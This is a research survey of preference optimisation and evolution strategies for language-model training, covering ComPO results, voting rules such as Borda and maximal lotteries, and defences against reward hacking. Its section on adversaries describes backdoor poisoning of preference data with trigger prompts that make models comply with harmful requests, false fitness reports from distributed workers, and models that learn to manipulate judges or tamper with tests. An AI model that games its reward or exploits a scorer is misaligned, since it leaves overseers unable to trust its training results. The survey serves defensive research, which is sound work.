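Chen and colleagues tested ComPO mainly as an extra stage after DPO or SimPO, a DPO variant that needs no reference model. In the DPO rows, the "before" figure is for a model trained with DPO on all the data, and the "after" figure is for one trained with DPO on only the "clean" pairs and then with ComPO on 100 noisy pairs. AlpacaEval 2 has GPT-4 Turbo compare each answer with one of its own, and reports a win rate corrected for answer length. Arena-Hard also uses GPT-4 Turbo as the judge but doesn't correct for length.

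| Model and earlier training | AlpacaEval 2 before | After | Arena-Hard before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Base, DPO | 9.7% | 11.7% | 2.9% | 3.2% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, DPO | 24.1% | 26.2% | 14.4% | 10.5% |
| Llama-3-8B-Base, DPO | 4.1% | 5.4% | 12.1% | 12.1% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, DPO | 32.6% | 35.8% | 22.9% | 23.1% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, SimPO | 40.2% | 42.3% | 20.8% | 22.0% |
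| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, SimPO | 48.7% | 49.5% | 36.3% | 37.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it, SimPO | 60.4% | 62.4% | 61.1% | 61.1% |

AlpacaEval 2 scores rose in every row, but the gains are small and at least one looks overstated. The 26.2% for Mistral-7B-Instruct matches the best of five runs that Chen and colleagues report elsewhere in the paper. Those runs averaged 25.0%, with a standard deviation of 0.9, so the average gain over DPO was 0.9 points, not 2.0. Increasing the number of perturbations from 1,600 to 5,400 raised the average to 26.5%, which makes a real improvement more plausible.

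The same model's drop on Arena-Hard may be due to shorter answers. Their average length fell from 513 to 468, and a judge biased towards long answers would score them lower.

The 2026 extension repeated the test on newer, smaller models, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. ComPO raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 15.3% to 16.2% for Qwen3-4B-Base, from 11.7% to 12.4% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and from 38.3% to 40.0% for Gemma-3-4B-it. Another version, which takes smaller steps as the model drifts from a reference, added 0.4 to 2.1 points.

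#### One layer at a time

ComPO normally perturbs only the output layer, which converts the network's final internal state into a score for each possible token. In Mistral-7B this layer has about 130 million weights, and each update changes roughly 1% of them. Training can therefore change the scores that a given internal state produces, but not how the network computes that state.

Perturbing two more blocks of weights along with the output layer raised the average AlpacaEval 2 score from 25.0% to 26.0%, a gain of about one standard deviation. This is encouraging, but the perturbed weights still made up only 250 million of the model's roughly 7 billion.

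Discarding small entries seems to matter more. With 3,300 perturbations, updates that changed every weight in the layer averaged 23.4%, slightly below DPO alone, while updates that kept 1% or 6% of the entries averaged about 26%. Keeping only 0.15% brought the score back down to 23.8%. Most of an unfiltered update is random sideways movement, so filtering out much of it could plausibly help ES with other kinds of reward too.

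ComPO's theory relies on the same idea. If the gradient is concentrated in about s weights, the number of comparisons per step grows with s · log(2d/s), and so rises only slowly with the size of the model. But the theorem also assumes that some smooth hidden objective agrees with all of the oracle's comparisons, which is hard to satisfy. One example has three settings of the weights, with these changes in log-likelihood relative to the first:

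| Setting | Preferred answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0 |
| b | +2 | +1 |
| c | +1 | −1 |

Moving between settings a and b changes both likelihoods in the same direction, so neither move counts as an improvement under the oracle, and the hidden objective must be equal at a and b. The same is true of b and c. But moving from a to c counts as an improvement, so the objective can't be equal at all three. No hidden objective is therefore consistent with the oracle's comparisons for a model that can reach these settings. The theorem describes an idealised case, and the evidence for ComPO is its benchmark results.

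### When people disagree

So far, we have assumed that votes are divided because people are unsure which answer is better. Votes may also be divided because people want different things, and then the way votes are combined determines whose preference the model follows.

Suppose five people rank three answers. Three rank A first, B second and C third, and the other two rank B first, C second and A third. Borda scoring gives an answer two points for each first place and one for each second place.

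| Answer | Points from the three | Points from the two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 2 |

B wins, although A beats both B and C by three votes to two. This makes A the Condorcet winner, the answer that beats every rival in a pairwise vote. Without C, A would win the Borda count by three points to two. The Borda count therefore violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, because its result depends on C, which everyone considers worse than B.

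Averaging comparisons can reproduce this result without anyone choosing Borda scoring. If people compare every pair of different answers equally often, A wins 60% of its comparisons, B wins 70% and C wins 20%, which is proportional to their Borda points. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof that standard reward models based on Bradley–Terry also implement Borda scoring.

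There is a reasonable case for B, since nobody ranks it last, while two of the five rank A last. Improving the optimiser can't settle whether a narrow majority should outweigh a broadly acceptable compromise, because that is a question about values.

#### Maximal lotteries

Maura-Rivero and colleagues favour a rule called the maximal lottery. A lottery here is a set of probabilities for giving each answer. Let M be a table of voting margins, so that M_AB is the number of people who prefer A to B minus the number who prefer B to A. A lottery p is maximal if

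pᵀMq ≥ 0 for every other lottery q

No other way of choosing answers would beat the maximal lottery on average. In the example above, it always gives A. If the votes instead form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A by equal margins, it gives each answer a third of the time.

The researchers tested the idea by asking a two-billion-weight Gemma 2 model for its favourite colour, using 2,048 simulated comparisons. With votes split as in the example, PPO with a reward model led it to answer with the Borda winner almost every time, while a self-play RL method led it to give the majority's choice. When they removed the irrelevant third colour, PPO switched to the majority's choice. With cyclic votes, self-play produced each colour about a third of the time, and PPO settled on one arbitrary colour.

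Supporters often describe maximal lotteries as the only rule of their kind that satisfies the conditions in Arrow's theorem, which shows that no ordinary voting rule can meet a short list of reasonable demands. That claim depends on how voters compare lotteries. The theorem described in Brandt's *Randomized Mechanisms Beyond Expected Utility* leads to voters who prefer whichever lottery is more likely to give them the better outcome. How much better that outcome is doesn't matter, so someone who mildly prefers A counts as much as someone who finds A intolerable.

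The maximal lottery is also less pluralistic than its name suggests. If one answer beats all the others, the rule always returns that answer, even if 49% of people dislike it.

#### Why the IPO loss leads there

*EGGROLL-IPO*, a paper by Lamerton, Sarkar and colleagues presented at a workshop of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, applied this rule to ES. It built on EGGROLL, the low-rank method of Sarkar and colleagues, because each machine needs to send back only one number per candidate. In principle, people could contribute computing time and their own preferences to a shared model without exchanging large gradients, though dishonest contributors could send false numbers.

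The simplest fitness gives a candidate +1 when someone prefers its answer and −1 otherwise. Lamerton and colleagues argue that adding up such votes leads back to Borda scoring. They replaced it with the loss from Identity Preference Optimisation (IPO), one of the direct preference methods in the same family as DPO. For a winning answer w and a losing answer l, the loss is

(log[π(w)/π_ref(w)] − log[π(l)/π_ref(l)] − 1/(2τ))²

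where π is the model's probability for an answer, π_ref is the reference model's, and τ sets how strongly training holds the model to the reference. A lower loss means a higher fitness.

If the pairs come from the model itself, the average loss over many votes is lowest when

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(W(y)/τ)

where W(y) is the chance that answer y beats an answer drawn from the current model. The last condition makes the difference. With a fixed set of rivals, a small τ would select the Borda winner. When the model supplies the rivals, they change as it learns.

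In the five-person example, suppose the model starts by giving each answer a third of the time. B has the highest win rate at first, mostly because it always beats C. The model begins to give A and B more often and C less often. Once it gives C less than 20% of the time, A's win rate overtakes B's, and the model shifts towards A. With a uniform reference and τ = 0.1, it would settle at about 64% A, 31% B and 5% C. With τ = 0.01, it would almost always give A.

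The stable point of this process is a Nash equilibrium, where no other way of answering does better against the model after accounting for the penalty for moving away from the reference. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* proves that IPO is equivalent in this sense to Nash Mirror Descent, a method for finding such equilibria. As τ approaches zero, the equilibrium becomes a maximal lottery.

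For this result to hold for ES, the unperturbed model should generate the pairs, and each candidate should change only the probabilities assigned to them. If candidates generated their own pairs, they could also lower the loss by producing pairs that are easy to fit.

Lamerton and colleagues report that the IPO fitness outperformed the ±1 fitness across three controlled experiments, with EGGROLL as the optimiser for both. One experiment used cyclic preferences, another tested whether an irrelevant alternative changed the outcome, and the third tested convergence on whole sequences.

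That design isolates the effect of the fitness, so it supports IPO over simple vote counting. It doesn't compare ES with GRPO or with online IPO trained by backpropagation. The loss is differentiable, and Maura-Rivero and colleagues had already reached maximal lotteries with RL, so ES isn't necessary for this way of combining preferences. ES could have an advantage if it lets many people contribute with little effort, but testing that would require real contributors and a count of the votes they had to cast.

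## What can an adversary do to the scores?

When training relies on many people's votes or computers, any contributor can lie. An adversary can corrupt the comparisons behind a reward model, tamper with the reward model or judge while it is scoring, or report a false fitness in distributed evolution strategies (ES). A defender can expose a false report by comparing workers' reports with one another, but this can't expose a corrupted scorer that every worker uses.

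### Poisoned preference data

Most research on poisoned preferences concerns backdoors, where a model behaves normally until a prompt contains a trigger the attacker chose. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, measured how much data an attacker must alter to make a model comply with harmful requests that contain the trigger. They used Llama-3 and Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion weights. The DPO figures below for poisoned pairs are from the smallest model.

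| Examples altered | Preference training | Harmful compliance with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 2% of refusal examples in fine-tuning | none | over 90% |
| 2% of refusal examples in fine-tuning | clean PPO or DPO | near 0% |
| 1.5% of preference pairs | DPO | 92.8% |
| 2% of preference pairs | DPO | 100% |
| 0.5% of refusal examples and 1% of preference pairs | DPO | 100% |
| 5% of preference pairs | PPO with a reward model | near 0% |
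| 2% of refusal examples and 5% of preference pairs | PPO with a reward model | high, except in the smallest model |

The reward model looks protective at first, since 5% of poisoned pairs achieved almost nothing under PPO while 2% was enough under DPO. But the same 5% preserved a backdoor that clean PPO would have suppressed, and planting that backdoor took only 90 of the 24,500 fine-tuning examples. A likely explanation is that PPO can reinforce only what the model already writes, so a model that always refuses gives a poisoned reward model nothing to reward. (The caption for the main PPO results names the smallest model, which the text describes as entirely resistant, so it's unclear which model they come from.)

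Sanderson and colleagues altered randomly chosen examples. Attackers who choose carefully can alter fewer, and *SAFER* (2025) cites earlier work that manipulated models by flipping 0.3% of preference labels. That would be about 200 of the 66,000 pairs behind DeepSeek's helpfulness reward model. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) gives a method for producing the same reward function as an existing attack with fewer flips. But *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) cites a proof that an attacker who can only add new comparisons may need many of them. The share of altered data is therefore a poor measure of danger unless we also know what the attacker can change.

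None of these studies used ES. The DPO figures don't transfer, because DPO trains the language model directly on the poisoned pairs. The reward-model results transfer in part. A poisoned reward model would give a response the same false score whichever method produced it, but ES with greedy decoding might never produce the responses that the reward model overrates. For ES to learn the backdoor, the trigger also has to appear in the training prompts. It did in the PPO training by Sanderson and colleagues, who reused the poisoned dataset. ES would be unlikely to learn the backdoor from separate, clean prompts.

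Poisoning that creates a general bias needs no trigger. If an attacker made a reward model favour longer answers on every prompt, ES could easily raise the score by making answers longer.

Sanderson and colleagues also describe GRPO as essentially robust to preference poisoning because it uses rule-based rewards. The protection comes from those rewards, so ES with a verifier would have it too, and GRPO would lose it if a learned reward model supplied the scores.

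### A compromised scorer

An attacker with access to the scoring stage could alter the reward model, the reference answers that a checker uses, or the text that an AI judge reads. Wang and colleagues describe models that learn to manipulate judges or tamper with tests during training, without an outside attacker. A deliberate attacker could exploit the same weak points.

The z-score doesn't remove corruption that depends on the response, but bounded rewards limit it. If each reward lies between 0 and 1 and the attacker controls the verdict on one prompt out of 20, a candidate's fitness can shift by at most 0.05. If the candidates' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 0.02, that shift is still 2.5 standard deviations. With 200 prompts, controlling one verdict shifts fitness by at most 0.005, but a larger batch helps only if the attacker's share of the prompts shrinks.

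If the attacker controls the whole scorer, the scores can look normal even when they are false. Honest workers would agree with one another, and recomputing a score would return the same false number. Detecting the problem requires a second scorer that the attacker doesn't control.

### One false report among 30

Workers in distributed ES exchange only fitnesses. Sarkar and colleagues' published pseudo-code for EGGROLL multiplies each perturbation by its raw fitness, so a large enough false fitness could move the weights any distance. Converting the fitnesses to z-scores prevents this because the squared z-scores always sum to N, which keeps the update at roughly its usual length.

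The lie can still take over the direction. Suppose 29 of 30 workers report ordinary scores and one reports an enormous number. The false report gets a z-score of √29, or about 5.4, and each of the others gets about −0.19. In a model with billions of weights, random perturbations are nearly at right angles to one another, so each candidate's share of the update's squared length is

Zₙ² / N

For the false report this is 29/30, or about 97%. The other candidates' results barely affect the update.

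Rejecting impossible scores doesn't solve the problem. If the honest fitnesses average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.02, a false report of 1.0 is within the permitted range but still supplies 92% of the squared length.

Centred ranks replace the 30 scores with −14.5, −13.5 and so on up to 14.5. The squares of these numbers sum to 2,247.5, and the top rank contributes 14.5² = 210.25, or about 9%. The top rank contributes the same amount whether its score is honest or false, so inflating a false score further has no effect once it ranks first.

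### Persistent lies

Ranking limits the influence of each report, but it can't prevent the same bias from recurring in every iteration. *Evo* 2023* (2024) describes two simple kinds of cheating worker in evolutionary computing, one that returns fitness unrelated to the candidate and one that returns it reversed. If a fraction f of the ES workers cheat, average progress falls to 1 − f of its honest value with unrelated scores and 1 − 2f with reversed scores, so it stops when half the workers reverse their scores. At f = 20%, restoring the accuracy of the update would take about 1.6 times as many candidates with unrelated scores and 2.8 times as many with reversed scores.

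Workers who share a different goal are more worrying. Suppose six of 30 workers rank a candidate highest if it helps their goal and lowest if it hurts. If the two goals are unrelated and the scores have no random error, progress on the intended task falls to roughly two thirds of what it would be if every worker were honest. The model also moves towards the six workers' goal, at about a quarter of that all-honest speed. This movement accumulates over iterations, just as useful learning does.

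A single worker pursuing its own goal would progress at about 5% of that speed with ranks. With z-scores and extreme reports, it would progress at about 15% of that speed, and honest progress would nearly disappear.

### Recovering the gradient despite false scores

Distributed-computing researchers use the term Byzantine for a participant that may send anything, including lies coordinated with other participants. Choromanski, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Blackbox Optimization for Reinforcement Learning*, developed a form of ES, RBO, that tolerates such reports. It treats each score as an approximate equation for the unknown gradient g:

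R(θ + σεₙ) − R(θ) ≈ σ g·εₙ

RBO then finds the g that minimises the sum of absolute errors in these equations. A few absurd scores affect this sum much less than they would affect a sum of squares.

Choromanski and colleagues proved that RBO recovers the gradient accurately even if up to 23% of the scores are arbitrarily wrong. But the guarantee requires the number of evaluations per update to be at least some constant multiple of the number of weights. With 30 candidates and four billion weights, there are far more unknowns than equations, so some gradient fits every score perfectly, including the false ones, and the fit can't reveal which scores are false. The guarantee also assumes that the remaining scores are nearly exact. If they aren't, the possible error grows with the square root of the number of weights.

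In tests on simulated robots with 20% of the measurements heavily corrupted, RBO had the highest median reward in all eight set-ups, though in one it beat a simpler ES method, ARS, by only 4,220 to 4,205. ARS beat the RL methods PPO and TRPO in six of the eight, but failed completely on one task. This is some evidence that ES handles gross errors in the reward better than RL does, but the results table has no scores for runs without corruption, so corruption may not explain all of the difference.

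### Several workers per perturbation

Ordinary ES assigns each candidate to one worker, so an unusual score could come from a worker that reports false scores or from an unusually good candidate. Discarding the highest and lowest of 30 scores would remove one extreme false score at either end, but also 19% of the squared rank weights.

In *Communication-Efficient Byzantine-Resilient Federated Zero-Order Optimization*, Neto, Bakshi and colleagues (2024) instead had every worker score the same perturbations. For each perturbation, their method, CYBER-0, drops an equal number of the highest and lowest reported scores and averages the rest (a trimmed mean). They proved that it converges when fewer than half the workers report false scores, provided the loss is strongly convex (bowl-shaped) and all workers draw their data from the same source.

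One experiment compared CYBER-0 with two robust methods that share full gradients, using each to train a simple classifier of handwritten digits. The table gives each method's test accuracy under an attack designed to damage that method.

| Lying workers | Krum | Trimmed mean of gradients | CYBER-0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 69.2% | 86.6% | 87.1% |
| 25% | 10.2% | 74.8% | 80.8% |
| 37.5% | 6.9% | 36.0% | 60.3% |

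Krum selects the single gradient closest to its neighbours. CYBER-0 held up best, but its accuracy still fell substantially before half the workers were adversarial.

*Byzantine-Resilient Zero-Order Optimization for Communication-Efficient Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (Egger, Bakshi and Bitar, 2025) extends the theory and reports results from fine-tuning the language model RoBERTa-large with three of 12 workers sending false values. Under the worst attack for each task, accuracy fell from 92.9% to 91.6% on sentiment, from 94.7% to 87.7% on question topics and from 84.3% to 76.1% on logical inference. These are classification tasks with known labels, so they don't test whether the method works with learned rewards for generated text.

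The general theorem requires about as many perturbations per step as there are weights. Under an extra assumption that limits how fast the loss can change, the number required grows only logarithmically with the number of steps. For nine honest workers, 20,000 steps and a 5% chance of failure, that is still about 1,000 perturbations per step. The RoBERTa experiments succeeded with one per step, which the theory doesn't yet explain.

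Trimming works poorly when honest workers disagree. When Neto and colleagues gave each worker different kinds of examples, liars reduced accuracy on question topics from 95.8% to 78.2%. When the workers had similar data, accuracy fell only from 95.4% to 92.1%. This is a serious problem for proposals like Lamerton and colleagues', in which people contribute their own preferences, because a trimmed mean could discard a sincere minority along with the liars.

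The extra evaluations also help average out random error if they use different prompts. In the earlier example with noisy verdicts and 20 prompts per candidate, having 12 workers score each candidate on separate prompts would take about a third more responses to reach the same accuracy, before trimming. With exact scores, it would take 12 times as many.

### Checking a reported score

*Byzantine-Resilient Learning Beyond Gradients* (Kucharavy, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2023) presents a checking protocol for a search that keeps only the best candidate. A worker that finds an improvement sends the candidate's seed and score, and any other worker can rebuild the candidate from the seed and confirm the score. This check takes one evaluation, even though finding the improvement may have taken many attempts. The protocol assumes that every worker has the full training data and that scoring is deterministic.

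The ES update uses every score, so checking all of them doubles the number of evaluations. Repeating a random 5% adds only 5% more, and a worker that lies 100 times then has a 0.6% chance of escaping every check. If the update uses ranks, the trainer could also repeat the three highest and three lowest of 30 candidates, which carry 49% of the squared weight. A lie has to move a candidate towards one end of the ranking to have much influence, so the scores at the ends are the most useful to check.

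Checks are harder when honest scores vary. If scores from a person, or from an AI judge that samples its verdicts, have a standard error of 0.08, two honest scores of the same candidate typically differ by about 0.11. A lie of that size would pass a single check, but over many checks a worker who lied regularly would show larger mismatches than the others. If each person is supposed to report a personal preference, there is no correct answer for anyone else to recompute.

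Kucharavy and colleagues contrast their method with gradient sharing, where checking an update means repeating the whole computation. The contrast is weaker for ES that averages scores, because a trainer who knows a worker's data can also recompute that worker's gradient, though this requires backpropagation as well as a forward pass. More importantly, if neither is detected, a false gradient can push the model in any direction, while a false fitness can only push it along a perturbation that the seed has already fixed.

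RL workers can also exchange text instead of gradients. In *Hail to the Thief*, Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025) studied GRPO with four workers that shared their responses and each scored all the responses. No worker could report false scores to the others, but a malicious one could submit correct answers containing unwanted content. GRPO rewards the whole response, so the honest workers' models learned the unwanted content along with the correct answers. With 1.5-billion-parameter models, nearly 100% of the honest workers' responses contained an inserted phrase within about 40 iterations, and more than half contained unwanted code in a programming test. Checking how likely each response was under the shared model, or having an AI judge filter the responses, stopped every attack except one that made correct answers needlessly long.

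An ES worker sends scores rather than text, so to teach the other models an unwanted phrase, it would have to wait for perturbations that make the phrase more likely and give them inflated scores over many iterations. This should be much slower than inserting the phrase into shared responses, but it would leave no suspicious text for a filter to catch.

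## Which defences suit black-box search?

Unintended errors in a reward model call for different defences from rewards that an adversary has falsified. Researchers have developed both kinds of defence mainly for RL and best-of-n sampling. Many of them change only the score, so they could easily be used with evolution strategies (ES), but almost all the evidence that they work still comes from RL and best-of-n sampling.

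### KL penalties

In ES, a KL penalty is one more term in the fitness:

Fₙ = Rₙ − λKₙ

Kₙ measures how far candidate n's outputs have moved from the starting model's, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Computing Kₙ requires log-probabilities from the starting model, so that model has to stay in memory and process every response again.

Greedy decoding biases the usual divergence estimate, which averages log(new probability / old probability) over randomly sampled outputs, because a greedy candidate produces only its most likely output. Suppose the starting model answers "yes" 90% of the time and "no" otherwise, and a candidate lowers "yes" to 60%. The true divergence is 0.31 nats, but the log ratio for the greedy answer is −0.41, so the penalty would reward the candidate for drifting. ES could avoid this by sampling the responses or by comparing the two models' full probability distributions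 at every token.

The choice of prompts for measuring the penalty also matters. Hoy and colleagues found that training on mathematics changed the model's answers to chemistry questions, which a penalty measured only on mathematics prompts would have missed.

Evidence from RL suggests that a penalty weak enough to allow learning often fails to stop reward hacking. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B against an AI judge that gave verdicts without reasoning first. Reward hacking, as assessed by a stronger judge, was similar at penalties from 0.001 to 0.1. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023), a penalty of 0.2 eliminated overoptimisation but significantly reduced the final gold reward. The penalty values in the two papers aren't directly comparable, because a penalty's effect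 depends on the scale of the reward.

ComPO, the comparison-based method of Chen and colleagues, controls drift through the step size instead. In the theoretical version, the algorithm computes a proposed update, measures the KL divergence of the resulting model and rejects the update if it exceeds a limit. The practical version samples responses from the current model, averages their log ratio per token, d, and multiplies the step size by

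1 / (1 + ρ · max(d − τ, 0))

With ρ = 10 and τ = 0.05, a drift of d = 0.15 halves the step. This damping raised Gemma-3-4B-it's Arena-Hard score from 57.7% to 63.3%, but the other two models gained only 0.5 and 0.6 points. Chen and colleagues call the practical rule a heuristic because it doesn't enforce the KL limit. They didn't compare it with a smaller fixed step.

The rule would take little compute in ES, because it needs log-probabilities only for the current model's responses, not all 30 candidates'. Smaller steps would also slow the random walk in the weights. But damping doesn't change the direction of the update, so a model moving towards an exploit would keep moving towards it, but more slowly.

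### Early stopping on a held-out judge

A held-out judge is a second scorer that is not used in the training reward. The experimenter uses it to score the model at intervals and keeps the version with the highest score. If the training reward keeps rising while the held-out score falls, the model has probably begun to exploit an error in the training reward that the held-out judge doesn't share. This form of early stopping can't detect errors common to both scorers.

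In ES, the judge should also score the unperturbed parent model. *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* found that ES can keep improving the parent even when every perturbed candidate scores worse than it does. Late in training on Sudoku, candidates perturbed at σ = 0.001 scored several standard deviations below their parent. The population's average fitness is therefore a poor guide to how good the parent is, and the parent is the model users will get. Scoring it adds one evaluation to the 30 that each iteration needs.

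Choosing the best-scoring checkpoint also favours checkpoints whose scores are too high by chance. Suppose the judge compares each checkpoint with the starting model on 500 prompts, which gives a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points. If ten checkpoints are equally good and their errors are independent, the highest score will overstate quality by about 3.4 points on average. With 100 checkpoints, that rises to 5.6 points.

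*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves an upper limit on this overstatement when a scorer picks the best of K responses. The limit grows only with √(log K), and the same reasoning applies to choosing among checkpoints. But if the search depends on earlier scores, the proof requires that the scorer's errors still average to zero given everything that happened before.

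Repeated use of a held-out judge can break that condition. An experimenter who uses it to choose the learning rate, then σ, then the prompts will tend to keep choices that produce models the judge overrates, so the judge gradually becomes part of the training reward. Fresh prompts reduce the sampling error but leave the judge's biases in place, so the final evaluation needs another judge that has influenced none of these choices. Afrin and Shihab also warn that judges may favour models from their own family, so a held-out judge may not be independent.

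Early stopping can't improve on the best model that training passes through. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) tracked gold reward during training with Dr.GRPO and found that it peaked at a KL divergence of about 100, then fell. Stopping at the peak would still have given a lower gold reward than their method, SignCert-PO, reached by the end of training.

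### Reward-model ensembles

An ensemble scores each response with several reward models. Coste and colleagues compared three ways of combining k scores:

- the mean, (1/k) · Σ rᵢ
- the minimum of the rᵢ
- the mean minus λ times the variance of the rᵢ

The table applies each rule to three answers, with λ = 0.5. Suppose the first answer is truly the best, one of the three models badly overrates the second, and all three models overrate the third because it is long.

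| Answer | Three scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 2.0, 2.2, 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| Overrated by one model | 1.5, 1.6, 4.4 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Overrated by all | 3.0, 3.1, 2.9 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 3.0 |

The minimum and the variance penalty both stop the second answer from beating the first, but none of the rules stops the third from winning.

Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds, and used a larger reward model as the gold standard. In some experiments, they flipped 25% of the preference labels to imitate disagreement between annotators. In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses, taking the minimum of the five scores or penalising their variance prevented overoptimisation, while taking the mean failed when the labels were noisy. In PPO, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced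 overoptimisation, but eliminating it also required a KL penalty of 0.01. This was a twentieth of the penalty needed with a single reward model, and it caused no notable loss of performance.

Ono and colleagues got worse results from the variance penalty. They used three smaller reward models so that the ensemble was about as large as the single model used by other methods. The ensemble beat ordinary Dr.GRPO with both models tested on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, but lost with all four models tested on summarisation. With the smallest, Pythia 1B, it won 6.1% of comparisons with human-written summaries, down from 15.7% before RL. Larger reward models didn't help in that case, so the reward models' small size doesn't fully explain the failure.

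#### What averaging can remove

Monteiro Paes and colleagues argue theoretically for using the ensemble's mean reward. They assume that a reward model's error on any given response averages to zero over possible training runs. As the ensemble grows, the gold reward of the optimally trained policy then approaches what training on the gold reward itself would give, and the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n reward models. They leave systematic bias, the kind of error that matters most here, to future work.

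Afrin and Shihab calculate what happens when errors are correlated. If J judges have errors with variance s² and average correlation c, the error variance of their mean is

s² · (1/J + c(J − 1)/J)

At c = 0.5, five judges are equivalent to 1.7 independent ones, and 100 judges to just under two. Disagreement between judges doesn't reveal the error they share. If every judge overrates long answers by the same amount, the scores look the same as if long answers were better. Afrin and Shihab prove that the judges' scores alone can't distinguish these cases, so detecting a shared error requires outside evidence or further assumptions.

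The outside evidence also contains errors. A reference judge's random errors enter every comparison with it, which makes all the other judges seem to share an error. Afrin and Shihab propose comparing the ensemble with two references that have independent errors and are preferably of different kinds, such as an exact checker and an AI judge.

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that ensembles of reward models didn't eliminate reward hacking, because all their members made similar errors. This was true even when the members came from different pretraining runs, although those ensembles generalised better than ones whose members differed only in fine-tuning. Five reward models that differ only in their fine-tuning seed are therefore a weak defence against length bias or flattery.

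#### Minimums and quantiles in ES

Both RL and ES can apply the minimum or the variance penalty to a single answer, but ES can also apply them to a whole candidate, which changes what they protect against. Suppose one judge scores a candidate's two answers 3 and 1, and another scores them 1 and 3. Taking the minimum for each answer and then averaging gives 1, while averaging each judge's scores and then taking the minimum gives 2. The per-answer minimum is better at blocking an answer that one judge overrates, whereas the minimum of the averages mainly guards against a judge that favours the candidate across the whole batch.

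ES could also use a low quantile of a candidate's scores as its fitness, such as the score that 90% of its answers exceed. One wildly overrated answer then couldn't make up for many poor ones. GRPO would need another rule to assign credit for the quantile to individual responses. If the scores follow a bell curve, estimating this quantile as precisely as the mean takes about 2.9 times as many prompts. This approach doesn't work with right-or-wrong rewards, because the quantile can only be 0 or 1.

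The number of reward queries grows with the size of the ensemble. The Countdown runs by Qiu and colleagues involved about three million responses, and scoring that many with five reward models would take 15 million queries, though no extra text generation. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) notes that ensembles also take extra memory and looks for ways to estimate uncertainty from a single reward model.

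### Discounting fragile scores

SignCert-PO, which Ono and colleagues introduced in April 2026, also works with a single reward model. It gives less weight to responses whose advantage could easily change sign, because training with the wrong sign makes a bad response more likely or a good one less likely.

Many reward models end with a linear layer, which turns a list of features h into a score by multiplying it by a list of weights w. For a response with advantage A, the smallest change in w that could flip the sign of A has length

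Δ = |A| / |h − h̄|

where h̄ is the average feature list over all responses to the prompt. SignCert-PO multiplies the advantage by 1 − ε/Δ, where ε sets how cautious it is. Suppose two responses both have an advantage of 0.5, but their features lie at distances of 1 and 10 from the average. Their values of Δ are 0.5 and 0.05. At ε = 0.1, the first keeps 80% of its advantage, while the second has its advantage reversed.

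Ono and colleagues tested the method on summarisation and AlpacaFarm. A gold model compared each answer with a human-written reference.

| Task and model | Before RL | Dr.GRPO | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 60.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 66.0% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 72.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 91.2% |
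| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 48.6% |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 50.8% |

SignCert-PO's gains are largest where Dr.GRPO did badly. On AlpacaFarm, Dr.GRPO left both models worse than before training, while SignCert-PO improved them. The two methods were nearly tied on summarisation with the Qwen models. SignCert-PO took about as long per step as Dr.GRPO. It still needed a KL penalty, since gold reward collapsed under both methods when the penalty was only 0.001. Ono and colleagues chose every method's settings by gold win rate, which users without a gold model couldn't do.

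Calculating Δ doesn't require gradients. SignCert-PO uses them only to update the language model. The calculation does require the reward model's internal features, so it can't be done with human raters or with AI judges that return only a verdict.

An ES version could treat the 30 candidates' answers to one prompt as the group, adjust each answer's advantage in the same way, and average the adjusted values over prompts to get each candidate's fitness. This is untested, and it would leave some biases in place, because a reward model that strongly favours long answers gives them advantages that are hard to flip.

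### Searching only trusted directions

Trusted-direction gradient alignment, which Deng and colleagues presented in May 2026, restricts how the language model can change. They first train it briefly on clean, supervised examples and apply a singular value decomposition to the resulting change in each weight matrix. The K strongest output directions form the columns of a matrix U. During RL, the method replaces each gradient G with

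U Λ Uᵀ G

where Λ gives more weight to the stronger directions. This removes any part of the gradient outside the trusted directions.

On the mathematics problems with a planted loophole, ordinary RL, gradient regularisation and sharpness-aware minimisation all ended with a true reward of zero after two epochs. The new method ended at 0.514, 0.529 and 0.510 with K = 1, 5 and 10. Under ordinary RL, the reward that included the loophole rose to about 0.9 within roughly 50 steps. With K = 5 or 10, the model showed no hacking until step 200, and with K = 1 the reward didn't reach about 0.9 within 400 steps.

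These are large differences for a preliminary study, but the method had clean training examples that the other methods didn't use. The entries of Λ sum to one, so the projection shortens the gradient as well as changing its direction. Part of the delay could therefore come from slower training, depending on the optimiser. A run with a lower learning rate would show how much.

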